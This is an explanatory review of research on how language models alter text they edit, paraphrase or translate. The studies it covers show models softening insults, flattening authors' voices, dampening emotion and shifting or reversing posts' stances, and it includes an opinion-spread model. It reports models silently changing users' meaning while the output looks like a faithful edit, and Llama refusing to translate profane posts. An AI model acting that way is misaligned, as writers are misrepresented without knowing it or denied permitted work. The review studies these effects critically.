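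The test was also hard for the language models because each judge rated one sentence at a time and never saw an original next to its paraphrase. A side-by-side comparison that asked explicitly about insults might work better, as Kaliutau's checklist did for changes of certainty. All six judges are small models from 2024 or early 2025, so the result is a warning about cheap automatic checks but doesn't show what the strongest current models would notice.

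### Rewriting the same text many times

A writer who repeatedly polishes an email with a language model may soften it a little more each time. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) studied this build-up in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They gave a model a human-written text and an instruction, then passed its output to a fresh copy of the same model with the same instruction, and so on for 50 rounds. They used six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and ran five such chains from each of 20 starting texts.

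One program estimated each text's toxicity, meaning how likely it was to be rude or disrespectful, from 0 to 1. Another scored how positive it was, from −1 to 1. Even when models were told to rephrase a text "without modifying its meaning", toxicity quickly fell to nearly zero, while the spread of positivity scores changed little. The texts apparently lost their rude words without becoming cheerful, as if "the hotel was a bloody disgrace" had become "the hotel was very disappointing".

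Perez and colleagues describe this as an attractor, a value toward which texts move wherever they start. To find it, they fit a straight line that predicts a text's final toxicity from its initial toxicity:

$$T_{50}=I+s\,T_0.$$

If the slope $s$ lies between −1 and 1, applying the line repeatedly leads to $I/(1-s)$. The strength of the attractor is defined as $1-s$. If $I$ were 0.01 and $s$ were 0.1, a very rude text with a toxicity of 0.9 would score 0.10 after 50 rounds and 0.02 after another 50, approaching a limit of about 0.011. The strength would be 0.9, so the starting toxicity would hardly affect the result.

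Toxicity had stronger attractors than positivity, length or reading difficulty. The pull was weaker when the model was asked to rephrase the text than when it was asked to take inspiration from it or continue it. For two models, the chat version and the version from before chat training ended at about the same low toxicity, but the chat version moved toward it more strongly, so chat training can explain only part of the effect.

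The toxicity scores depend heavily on rude wording, so a polite insult could score low in all 50 rounds. The experiment also used only 20 starting texts, although a repeat with 100 gave similar results.

In a more recent experiment, *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran Gemini 3.0 Flash in chains of 100 steps. (This is Emilio Ferrara, and the paraphrase study is by Alfio Ferrara.) They wrote five versions of a social media post about leaving a job and moving to Seattle, each expressing a different emotion. At each step, the model had to share "the important parts" with the next one. After the last step, they asked for a version for a human reader. The table gives the share of 100 chains in which a model acting as judge still chose the original emotion.

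| Emotion of the post | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | In the version for a human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 99% | 94% | 59% |
| Disgust | 16% | 4% | 1% |
| Anxiety | 100% | 96% | 27% |
| Joy | 100% | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 38% | 32% | 24% |

The disgusted post is the closest to an insult, since it condemned its target morally and used the language of contamination. Ghafouri and Ferrara think that simple emotions survive better than complex ones. A simpler explanation is that the angry post described a betrayal and a forced departure, which a summary would keep. Disgust depends more on word choice. With only one post for each emotion, the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

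The judge also had to choose one of the five emotions and could not choose neutral. It classed 61 per cent of the texts that had originally expressed disgust as hopeful, but rated their hope at only about 3 out of 5 and their overall feeling as close to neutral. It is therefore safer to say that the disgust disappeared than that it turned into hope.

The drop in anger at the final step is the most relevant result for a writer. The angry tone had remained through 100 rounds of summarising, but a single request to share the text with a human reader removed it in about a third of the chains. A model may soften text more when the prompt mentions a human reader. The final prompt asked the model to pass on information, so the result is only indirect evidence about requests to polish a text.

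### Insults in translation

Translators have to replace every word, as paraphrasers do, but translation has written rules for handling profanity. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, compared the rules behind four collections of translated social media posts. The rules differed on slang, capital letters and hashtags, but all four sets had translators render an openly written swear word with an equivalent in the other language. By that standard, replacing it with a milder expression is a fault, which the researchers call censoring.

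They then gave the posts to three small models, with and without the rules. Gemma 2 usually translated the posts but chose softer words. Llama 3.1 refused to translate some posts. Tower, a model built for translation, didn't refuse the way Llama did, but it largely ignored the style rules.

One French post used a crude idiom to complain about being woken up. By default, Gemma translated it as "I had a rough awakening", but with the rules it wrote "I had a shitty wake-up". COMET, a widely used program for scoring translations, gave the two versions 72.7 and 73.0 out of 100, a difference too small to be meaningful by the researchers' rule of thumb. A developer who relied on that score would have no reason to prefer the version that kept the swearing.

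The rules also sometimes led Gemma to add swear words that were not in the source. Llama's refusal rate rose from at most 3 per cent to as much as 8 per cent, probably because the rules mentioned profanity.

Specialised training can remove the refusals. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 on toxic and harmless posts in 17 languages, before and after further training on translation. Refusals fell in every language. Annotators checked a sample of posts that an automatic detector had flagged as refused and found that the retrained model had translated all of them.

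The same research gives some indirect evidence that translation doesn't remove all of the offence. It tried to detect abusive posts by translating them into English and running an English toxicity detector. In 13 of 16 languages, the best combination of translator and detector did better than the best available detector that worked in the original language and hadn't been trained on similar posts. That would hardly be possible if the translators had made every insult polite. The result doesn't show that the insults kept their full strength, because a detector can also recognise weakened ones.

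Giving a model examples may work better than giving it rules. Ge, Chua and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini, the model from the paraphrase experiment, to translate posts from Singlish, the informal English of Singapore, into Chinese, Malay and Tamil (*Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation*). Their prompt included 10 to 20 sample translations that annotators had chosen or written to keep the slang and harshness of the originals. Other annotators then rated 200 new translations from 1 to 5 for how well they conveyed both meaning and tone.

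The translations averaged 3.83 in Chinese and 4.09 in Malay, close to the ratings of the samples (4.07 and 4.08). In Tamil they averaged only 2.49, against 3.30 for the samples. The Tamil annotators reported softened insults, polite substitutes and a flat tone, even when the meaning was right. Only two annotators rated the Tamil, and much Singlish slang has no direct Tamil equivalent. The annotators did not rate translations made without the samples, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the samples helped. It shows that GPT-4o-mini can keep a harsh tone reasonably well when the prompt makes clear that it should.

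Strongly worded instructions to preserve tone can make a translation harsher than the original. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) includes a prompt for translating English tweets into Polish that tells the model to preserve vulgarity, sarcasm and aggression exactly. Its sample translation turns "smh", a mild abbreviation for "shaking my head", into a strong Polish swear word, even though the same prompt lists "smh" among the abbreviations to leave unchanged.

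It is unclear whether newer translation systems soften insults, because their developers tend to check whether the systems add toxic language. Meta's Omnilingual MT covers more than 1,600 languages. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, checked whether it and two older systems made texts more toxic, and flagged fewer than 1.5 per cent of the translations. They suggest that the systems "reliably preserve the toxicity profile of source texts". But the source sentences came from a collection written to be free of toxic language, so they contained no insults to soften.

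### Open refusal and silent softening

Softening is harder to notice than a refusal. When a model refuses, the writer gets a warning or an apology instead of the text, and can reword the request, try another model or make the edit by hand. A softened text looks like a successful edit because it is fluent, covers the same subject and has nothing to show that a word is missing.

In the paraphrase experiment, Ferrara and colleagues counted 232 refusals among the 70,041 outputs, about one in 300. But GPT-4o-mini moved about five in six of the taboo sentences in the rated sample to a milder level, a change that counting refusals would miss.

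Writers can catch softening in their own language by comparing the edited text with the original line by line, but they can't do this with a translation they can't read. If a model softens a complaint while translating it, the recipient sees only the polite version. Translating the result back can help, but a second model may soften the text again or restore harshness that the translation lacked.

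When a developer reports that a new model refuses less often, that doesn't show whether the model preserves insults. The retrained Llama in *Translate, then Detect* produced translations where the earlier version had produced none, which is a clear gain for its users. But the refusal count would be just as low if every one of those translations had replaced an insult with a mild complaint.

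## What happens to emotion, formality and the author's voice?

Most text that people ask a model to edit contains no insults, but editing can still change its tone. The most detailed evidence comes from van Nuenen's experiment, in which GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 300 personal stories.

### Three hundred personal stories

The stories, which average 244 words, come from a research collection of first-person accounts, including Reddit posts, written recollections, student confessions from Facebook and transcribed oral histories. Van Nuenen chose this kind of writing because readers tend to treat its small features, such as a contraction or a repeated word, as signs of a real person who lived through the events.

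Each model rewrote every story under three requests, producing 2,700 rewrites. One request was to "improve" the story while preserving its meaning, another was simply to rewrite it, and the last was to improve it "while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone". A program compared each rewrite with its original on 13 markers, which are countable features such as contractions, commas and average word length. Scholars use features like these to work out who wrote a disputed text.

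When asked simply to improve the stories, all three models changed each of the 13 markers in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31 per cent and first-person pronouns by 9 per cent. Words became 8.5 per cent longer, and one measure of vocabulary variety rose by 53 per cent. Commas increased by 67 per cent, from about 8 to 13 per story, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26 to 72 per cent.

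The loss of pronouns is much smaller than the 40 to 60 per cent that Abdulhai and colleagues found in general revisions of student essays. Some of the gap arises because they counted all pronouns. Genre probably explains more of it, because the story of a breakup needs "I", unlike an essay about self-driving cars.

One of the stories is about a breakup. Near the end, the writer says:

> I'm so lost and hurt and I can't stop crying.

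GPT-5.4, with the request to improve the story, wrote:

> I feel so lost and hurt, and I cannot stop crying.

The writer is as unhappy in the new version as in the original, and counting emotion words would show little difference. But the original runs on without a pause, as upset people do, while the new version has a comma and no contractions. It also changes "I'm lost" to "I feel lost", which is slightly more detached.

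Van Nuenen chose this pair because it shows a large change, so it is not typical. On average, GPT-5.4 added contractions to the Reddit posts and the written recollections, and removed them from the transcribed speech. The 31 per cent fall combines these opposite changes. This looks more like a shift towards a standard level of informality than a general tendency to remove contractions.

Five further counts measure how the narrator tells the story. Verbs of action and perception became rarer, as did phrases such as "I walked" and causal words such as "because". Phrases of hindsight ("looking back") and abstract nouns ("realization") became more common. Van Nuenen interprets this as a move from narrating events as they happened to reflecting on them afterwards. The averages support that reading, although these effects are smaller than most of the changes in vocabulary and punctuation. Individual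 stories can change in the opposite direction. In the breakup story, for example, GPT-5.4 added a "because" to a sentence that had none.

These changes don't depend on the word "improve". When the request said only "rewrite", all 13 markers moved in the same directions, and slightly further on average. But none of the requests asked for proofreading, so the experiment doesn't show how much a grammar check would change a story's voice.

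### Differences between the models

The table gives the average size of the 13 effects, measured by Cohen's d and ignoring direction. The last column shows how often a program could match a rewrite to its original.

| Model | "Improve" | "Rewrite" | "Improve", keeping the voice | Matched to its original after "improve" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 | 1.7% |
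| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 | 1.0% |
| Average | 1.11 | 1.16 | 0.76 | |

GPT-5.4 changed the stories less than half as much as the other two models did when asked to improve them, and it also made the smallest changes under the other two requests. GPT-5.4 and Gemini merged sentences, leaving four or five fewer per story, while Claude's versions had about nine more than the originals. Average sentence length rose for all three models, so Claude must have made the stories considerably longer, a change that none of the 13 markers measures.

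For the matching test, a program reduced every text to a few statistics about its letter patterns and word length, then found which of the 300 originals was closest to each rewrite. Guessing would be right once in 300 attempts. The program correctly matched about 43 of GPT-5.4's rewrites, five of Claude's and three of Gemini's. Using statistics about common words instead gave similar results (about 47, seven and one).

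Despite these low figures, a person could easily match the stories from their events. The test measures only whether certain habits of style survive, and a few statistics are weak evidence of who wrote a 244-word text. There was also no comparison with a human editor, who might score low too, because correcting the spelling and breaking up run-on sentences would also change the letter patterns. The gap between the models is more informative, because the same test was used for all three.

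The models rank in almost the opposite order on a different measure. Van Nuenen used GPT-2, an old and small language model, to estimate how predictable each text was. Lower scores mean more predictable text. The originals averaged 22.8, Gemini's rewrites 21.8, Claude's 20.7 and GPT-5.4's 17.7. GPT-5.4, which best preserved the writers' measurable habits, therefore also wrote the most predictable prose. Correcting spelling makes a text more predictable, which may explain part of the drop, and few writers would object to that part.

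### Asking the model to keep the voice

The instruction to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone reduced the average effect by 32 per cent, from 1.11 to 0.76. The effects on emotion words and word length fell by roughly 55 per cent, but those on first-person pronouns and function words (small grammatical words such as "the" and "of") fell by only 10 to 15 per cent. Vocabulary still became 35 per cent more varied, compared with 53 per cent under the plain request.

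The next table shows contractions and the five counts of how the narrator tells the story. Each figure is Cohen's d averaged over the three models, and a minus sign means the feature became rarer.

| Feature | "Improve" | "Improve", keeping the voice |
|---|---|---|
| Contractions | −0.48 | about 0 |
| Verbs of action and perception | −0.31 | −0.01 |
| Abstract nouns | +0.58 | +0.14 |
| "I" or "we" followed by an action | −0.29 | −0.20 |
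| Phrases of hindsight | +0.49 | +0.33 |
| Causal words | −0.47 | −0.39 |

Van Nuenen concludes that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes. The emotion words and pronouns fit that conclusion, but the table fits it poorly. Without the instruction, the models removed contractions and action verbs, and the instruction almost eliminated both average effects. The models kept adding phrases of hindsight even with the instruction.

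The request mentions "emotional tone", which may explain the result for emotion words. It doesn't mention pronouns or causal words. It also leaves out the plain request's clause about preserving meaning, so the two requests differ in more than one way. Testing "voice" and "emotional tone" separately would show which phrase made the difference.

An average effect near zero can also hide large changes. Suppose three stories contain 2, 6 and 10 contractions, and a model gives each of them 6. The average hasn't moved, so Cohen's d is 0, but the stories no longer differ on this feature. Something like this seems to have happened with Claude. On a wider set of 58 features, its rewrites varied less than the originals on 45 under the plain request and on 55 under the voice instruction. The typical distance of a story from the average style shrank by 9 per cent under the plain request and 16 per cent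 under the voice instruction. So the voice instruction kept Claude's averages closer to the writers' but made the stories more alike. It did not increase this narrowing in GPT-5.4's rewrites, and increased it only slightly in Gemini's.

In one story, the writer sees that a stranger on a chat server has changed their name to "disgusting trash" and sends them a kind message, explaining, "I became worried". Claude, told to preserve the voice, wrote "Something inside me shifted." It also turned a passing "including strangers" into "Even strangers. Maybe especially strangers." The new text has a voice, but it sounds more like a literary essay than like the writer. Perhaps the word "voice" led Claude to make the text more expressive. Van Nuenen suggests something similar but acknowledges that the mechanism is speculative.

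How useful the instruction is to a writer depends on the model. It reduced the average effect for all three models, but Claude and Gemini still changed the stories more with it than GPT-5.4 did without it.

### Texts by different writers become more alike

The same narrowing appears in other genres. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, analysed more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories, local news, research abstracts, essays and political speeches. In one experiment, they used neutral requests to have models polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science papers from before ChatGPT. They scored the complexity of each text's writing and measured how widely the scores varied before and after polishing.

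Across the collections and models, rewriting reduced the variance of these scores by 21 to 50 per cent. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so these percentages make the change look larger than it would to a reader. The standard deviation fell by about 11 to 29 per cent. Writers with complex styles and those with plain styles still differed after the edit, but by less.

The models were GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro, all well out of date by August 2026, when *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work. Newer models may behave differently, but van Nuenen found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduced variance by a median of 26 per cent under the plain request. The two studies measured different features, so their figures are only roughly comparable, but they give no sign that the problem has disappeared.

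Sourati and colleagues also looked for the effect outside the laboratory, in texts published since 2018. Writing complexity varied less after ChatGPT's release in all three of their collections. This is weaker evidence about editing, because variation in the research abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT, and in local news the amount of AI-written text did not significantly predict the decline. Their detector also can't distinguish text written with a model from text only polished with one.

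The rewrites seemed to keep the original meaning, since 87 per cent scored above 0.95 for similarity to the original. The score is based on embeddings, so it could miss a reversed claim. The scores for the personal stories came from a different embedding model, so the higher scores here are not evidence that the older models were more faithful.

An edit can preserve a text's meaning and still remove information about its writer. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that computer programs that guess personal characteristics from writing became six percentage points less accurate after the text was rewritten. The link between pronoun use and extraversion weakened, as one might expect if models cut pronouns. The link between negative-emotion words and neuroticism survived, but this means only that writers who used more of these words than others still tended to do so after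 the edit. Every writer could have used a third fewer negative words, or a third more, without breaking the link.

### Does editing dampen emotion or add to it?

Emotional vocabulary increased after editing in two experiments. In the personal stories, emotion words rose by 14.4 per cent under the plain request. In the general revisions of the student essays, positive words rose by 37 to 54 per cent, negative words by 24 to 38 per cent and words linked to trust by 17 to 53 per cent. Abdulhai and colleagues say in their introduction that positive and negative sentiment roughly doubled, which is more than their figures show. The increases were larger when the models didn't receive the experts' comments on the drafts, so the comments were not responsible for them.

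A study of social media posts found the opposite. Yifei Wang, Ashkan Eshghi, Yi Ding and Ram Gopal published it in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2025, and ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions* describes the results. The team had several models rephrase 50,000 tweets about climate change, then scored both versions with standard sentiment programs. Strongly positive and strongly negative tweets both moved towards neutral. The same happened with Amazon reviews and with different prompts, including an explicit instruction to preserve the sentiment.

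In an earlier working paper using GPT-4, the same team found a larger shift for negative tweets than for positive ones, as Turner reports in *How Gen AI Changes the Sentiment of What we Write*. The researchers could also estimate a tweet's original sentiment from its rephrased version, which suggests that the models reduced the differences between tweets without erasing them. Such estimates are useful for studying public opinion, but they don't help a writer whose angry post now sounds mild.

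**How the measures differ.** The two experiments that found an increase counted matches with the NRC Emotion Lexicon. The working paper used VADER, a program that gives each text one overall score. VADER adds up ratings for the positive and negative words, adjusts for things like negation, capital letters and exclamation marks, and converts the total $s$ into a score between −1 and 1:

$$\text{score}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+15}}.$$

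A text can gain both positive and negative words and still move towards neutral on this scale. Suppose an essay has 6 positive words, each adding one point, and 8 negative words, each subtracting one. Its total is −2 and its score is −0.46. If an edit raises the number of positive words by 50 per cent, to 9, and the number of negative words by 25 per cent, to 10, the total becomes −1 and the score −0.25. Both increases are within the ranges found for the student essays.

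However, this can't explain the positive tweets. A text with 8 positive and 4 negative words scores 0.72. After the same percentage increases, it has 12 positive and 5 negative words and scores 0.88, further from neutral. If models had treated the tweets as they treated the essays, the positive tweets should have become more positive.

The share of emotion words can also rise without anyone adding emotion. The NRC figures are shares of the whole text, and models remove many small grammatical words, which increases the share of everything else. In the personal stories, the share of function words fell by 8.4 per cent. If they made up about half of each story, the share of other words would have risen by the same percentage, which is more than half of the increase in emotion words. This effect doesn't fully explain the increase in the essays. Models cut determiners (such as "the" and "this")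 there by 25 to 50 per cent and also cut pronouns. But even if these two classes made up a fifth of an essay and that share halved, the share of other words would rise by only an eighth.

**How the texts differ.** People often express emotion in tweets through capitals, exclamation marks and slang, and VADER's ratings take these into account. If "This is a DISASTER!!!" has a total of −4 and an edit to ordinary punctuation makes it −3, the score goes from −0.72 to −0.61 even though the words are the same. The NRC count would not change. A newspaper-style essay has few exclamation marks to remove, but a model that strengthens its arguments will use words for benefits and harms. For example, one general revision of a student essay added that self-driving cars had the "potential to save lives".

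The topic may matter too. Xu, Zhu and colleagues had four models continue or answer climate posts from Twitter and Reddit, and the models' text expressed weaker negative emotion than text by people. The models were writing new text rather than editing, but the result would fit a tendency to write about climate change in a calm, neutral way.

**How the requests differ.** Emotion words rose in the personal stories even when a model was asked only to rewrite the story, which is very close to asking it to rephrase the story. This counts against the otherwise plausible explanation that a request to revise an essay invites a model to make it more persuasive, while a request to rephrase a tweet does not.

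Some of the dampening may instead be a statistical accident. A tweet may get an extreme score because it contains one highly rated word, and almost any paraphrase, including a person's, would score closer to the middle. But other tweets would become more extreme through similar accidents, leaving the overall spread about the same. Eshghi told Turner that the spread had shrunk, so at least some of the dampening is probably real.

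Other results make a single explanation harder to defend. When Perez and colleagues had models rephrase texts 50 times in a row, the spread of positivity scores changed little, but a single pass shrank it for the tweets. Huber and Niklaus found that programs rated improved versions of the same student essays as more negative, although positive words increased more than negative ones in the other experiment on those essays. Differences between models may partly explain these conflicts, since no two of the studies used the same set of models.

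Applying both measures to the same rewrites would settle part of the question. Van Nuenen has released all 2,700 rewrites and the code, so anyone could score them with VADER and check whether the stories that gained emotion words also moved towards neutral. People would still have to judge whether "I cannot stop crying" sounds less upset than "I can't stop crying", because neither program would detect a difference.

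## Does editing shift the position the author takes?

An edit can change a text's tone without changing its position. "This idiotic tax must go" and "There are good reasons to abolish this tax" (both invented) take the same side. A change in tone is therefore weak evidence of a change in position. Huber and Niklaus found that Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, tended to make the argumentative texts it improved more neutral in tone, but a neutral text can still argue for any position. In online political discussion, language models even push positions further apart while making the feelings milder, according to *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026).

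### Thirteen contested topics

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues ran the largest test of whether editing shifts an author's position, published in May 2026 as *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They took human-written texts that earlier researchers had labelled as for or against something, and had language models turn them into better social media posts.

The texts came from two collections. One contains Twitter posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The other contains single sentences from the web about abortion, cloning, the death penalty, gun control, marijuana legalisation, the minimum wage, nuclear energy and school uniforms. Abortion is in both, so there are 13 topics in total.

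The nine models belong to the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. Anyone can download all of them except GPT-5.6 Luna, which runs only on OpenAI's service. For the Twitter posts, the models were asked to improve the post, make it more engaging or write a more polished version. For the web sentences, they were asked to turn the argument into a post, which is closer to drafting than to editing. Under a standing instruction in both tasks, the models had to keep "the user's voice and meaning" and write two or three sentences. Each model answered every request five times.

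This imitates an "improve my post" button. LinkedIn offered one for more than two years before withdrawing it in 2026.

### Turning a position into a number

Tsirtsis and colleagues needed a program that could score thousands of posts from 0 (against) to 1 (for). They built it from embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts. For each topic, they averaged the embeddings of the human texts labelled "for", and did the same for those labelled "against". A new text then gets a score based on which average it is closer to. If its similarity to the "for" average is $a$ and its similarity to the "against" average is $b$, the score is

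$$x=\frac{e^{a/\tau}}{e^{a/\tau}+e^{b/\tau}}.$$

When $a$ and $b$ are equal, the score is 0.5. The constant $\tau$ sets how quickly the score moves away from 0.5 as $a$ and $b$ diverge. If $\tau$ were 0.02, a text with similarities of 0.62 and 0.60 would score 0.73. The final score is an average over five embedding models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

The bias of an edit is the edited text's score minus the original's:

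$$\beta=y-x.$$

One Twitter user wrote that "trying to make this world a better place for everyone makes me ugly", with the hashtag #feminist. The post scored 0.704. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote it to begin "I'm proud to stand up for a world where everyone can thrive", and the new version scored 0.965, a bias of +0.26 in favour of feminism.

The main analysis includes only edits that stayed on the author's side of 0.5. Tsirtsis and colleagues reason that people would be unlikely to publish a post that contradicts their own position, so the shifts that matter most are those small enough for people to accept. They sampled up to 200 posts from each side of each topic, using only originals that the program had classified correctly.

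### Which way the posts moved

Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, moved the Twitter posts towards "for" on every topic except atheism. Most other models showed a similar pattern, although the average shift was too small to distinguish from zero for a few combinations of model and topic. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), the researchers' own summary, lists gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism among the positions the models shifted text towards, and atheism and the death penalty among those they shifted it away from.

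The size of the shift is clearest in the edits that moved a text to the opposite side of an issue. Tsirtsis and colleagues counted these separately and found that they mostly went in the same direction as the smaller shifts. The table shows how often the program placed the edited text on the opposite side from the original. The first six topics are from the Twitter posts and the last three from the web sentences.

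| Topic | Gemma 3 12B, against → for | Gemma 3 12B, for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna, against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna, for → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
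| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Marijuana legalisation | 26.0% | 1.3% | 14.8% | 1.2% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |

GPT-5.6 Luna reversed the position of far fewer posts than Gemma did, but it still reversed anti-feminist posts about 20 times as often as pro-feminist ones. On atheism, its reversals leaned slightly in the opposite direction from Gemma's. The bigger Llama and Gemma models reversed fewer anti-feminist posts than their smaller versions, but the bigger Qwen model reversed more.

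Some edits clearly reversed the author's position. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote a post containing the hashtag #AbortionIsMurder to end in #ProChoice. Another user had mocked the United Nations with "ice cracking in the summer?? SO ALARMING" and the hashtag #climatechangehoax. Ministral 3 8B treated the sarcasm as real alarm, added "new research" that the user hadn't mentioned and changed the hashtag to #ClimateAction. A third post asked whether the country was "so desperate" that it would consider "a 60+ woman as president". Qwen3 32B turned it into an appeal to "embrace the power of experience".

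The position in a short post is especially easy to reverse, because a single hashtag or sarcastic phrase may be all that shows which side the writer is on. If a model misses the sarcasm or replaces the hashtag, the edited post no longer shows the writer's position. An essay repeats its position many times, so these percentages probably don't apply to longer texts.

### Do the models add their own opinions?

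Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether models shift people's writing towards what the models would write themselves. They had each model complete the statement "Regarding [topic], I believe that" and scored the answer with the same program. They then compared these scores with the average bias the model had added to people's posts.

The correlation between stated opinion and bias was 0.41, a moderate link that accounts for about 17 per cent of the variation ($0.41^2\approx0.17$). The models also resembled one another closely, so testing several of them on the same few topics gives less independent evidence than the number of data points suggests.

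Atheism is the exception. The models wrote favourably about it when asked for an opinion, but their edits tended to shift posts against it. Someone who had only asked the models for their views would have predicted the wrong direction.

The printed examples suggest that the models may shift a post's position by removing its mockery, rather than because of any leaning of their own. The posts in favour of atheism mostly attack religion. One argued that God must be impossible because miracles are, and Llama 3.1 8B returned a post saying that calling miracles impossible limits God's power. Another said that Jesus "wasn't real", and Gemma 3 12B wrote that his story "continues to inspire and challenge us today". When a post consists of mockery, removing the mockery may leave only a respectful remark about religion. This would also help explain why Gemma's average shift was in favour of both Hillary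 Clinton and Donald Trump, which a simple political leaning would not easily explain. It explains the death penalty results less well, because the web sentences are mostly arguments, not insults. Tsirtsis and colleagues did not separate the effect of removing mockery from the effect of a leaning in the model.

### Stronger wording or a different position?

The score measures how confidently the program can place a text on one side, but Tsirtsis and colleagues interpret it as the strength of the opinion. One Twitter user wrote that people kept asking whether they were going to be a vicar and that they were "scared it might actually happen". The program scored this 0.231 on atheism, which means fairly clearly against. In Gemma 3 27B's version, the user asked for prayers and a sign to "help me discern this calling", and the score fell to 0.061. The writer's view of atheism is much the same in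 both versions, but the new one contains more religious vocabulary.

Stronger wording alone should not produce a directional bias, though, because the sample contained posts from both sides. Suppose an edit makes every post more emphatic, moving a supporter's post from 0.7 to 0.9 and an opponent's from 0.3 to 0.1. The biases of +0.2 and −0.2 cancel. They stop cancelling if one side starts closer to its end of the scale. An opponent's post that already scores 0.05 can fall by at most 0.05, so strengthening both sides would look like a shift towards "for". The reversals avoid this problem, since making an argument more emphatic never moves it across 0.5.

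Tsirtsis and colleagues checked the program in several ways:

- **Accuracy.** It labelled 87 per cent of the Twitter posts and 90 per cent of the web sentences correctly. It did worst on feminism, with 82 per cent.
- **Format.** A version built from the web sentences on abortion still labelled 84 per cent of the Twitter posts on abortion correctly, and the reverse test gave 83 per cent. So it doesn't depend heavily on one style of text.
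- **Known leanings.** They told Gemma 3 12B to hold views ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, then repeated the editing. The bias moved as expected. The push in favour of abortion weakened and finally reversed as the instructions became more conservative.
- **Reversals.** Putting the reversed posts back into the main analysis did not change its overall pattern.

The test with known leanings is the most convincing, because it shows that the score responds when a model's slant changes. It doesn't rule out that the score also responds to politeness. On Twitter, posts against feminism tend to be hostile, and a program trained on such posts might classify any friendly post about feminism as support. That could inflate the 61 per cent figure for Gemma. Random errors would not explain that figure, since they should have produced more than 0.4 per cent in the other direction.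 There is no comparison with human editors. If careful editors polished the same posts without changing anyone's position and the scores still rose, the rise would show how much of the bias is style. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that human participants would help to deal with the program's inaccuracies.

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) describes a British experiment in which 1,501 adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals, drawn from a pool balanced between left-wing and right-wing views. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then produced another version of each paragraph, which the writers could correct. About ten people rated each paragraph without knowing that AI might be involved. On a 100-point scale, they rated the writers' political opinions 4.5 points more extreme in the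 versions produced with a model.

That average includes paragraphs that a model wrote from a few bullet points, or from only a rating of how far the writer agreed. Editing distorted readers' impressions less. Across 20 rating scales, including extremity, the typical change was 10.5 points when the model had only the rating, 6.0 when it improved the writer's own paragraph and 4.8 when it rewrote that paragraph. So the effect of editing on perceived extremity is probably below 4.5 points. Adding an instruction to preserve the writer's position reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 6.2 points, a drop that could be chance. But Röttger and colleagues tested the instruction only on paragraphs that models wrote from bullet points.

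Their result and the result for social media posts describe different shifts, though a single edit can combine some of each. A model that makes everyone sound more extreme moves the stated positions of supporters and opponents further apart, while a model with a directional bias moves both groups toward the same side, which strengthens one group's position and weakens the other's.

### How small shifts could spread through a network

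A shift of 0.02 in one post hardly matters. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked what would happen if the same model made that shift in everyone's posts, and people then adjusted their opinions to what they read. They adapted a standard model from mathematical sociology by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, in which people repeatedly average their original opinion with the opinions around them:

$$x_i(t+1)=\lambda_i\,x_i(0)+(1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\,f\big(x_j(t)\big).$$

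Here $x_i(t)$ is person $i$'s opinion after $t$ rounds, and $\lambda_i$ is the weight that person gives to their starting opinion. $W_{ij}$ is the share of attention they give to person $j$, and the shares add up to 1. The function $f$ is the edit, so people see only the edited versions of their neighbours' posts.

Suppose everyone starts at 0.4, slightly against some proposal, and gives that starting opinion a weight of 0.2. Each edit turns an opinion $x$ into $0.9x+0.06$. The first edit changes 0.4 to

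$$0.9\times0.4+0.06=0.42.$$

After reading posts at 0.42, everyone moves to $0.2\times0.4+0.8\times0.42=0.416$. They write again, the model edits again, and the posts now express 0.434. The next round takes opinions to 0.428, and the one after that to 0.436. The process stops when a round no longer changes anything:

$$x=0.2\times0.4+0.8\,(0.9x+0.06),\qquad x=\frac{0.128}{0.28}\approx0.457.$$

The group settles 0.057 above its starting point of 0.4, where it would have stayed without the edits. This shift is nearly three times the shift from a single edit.

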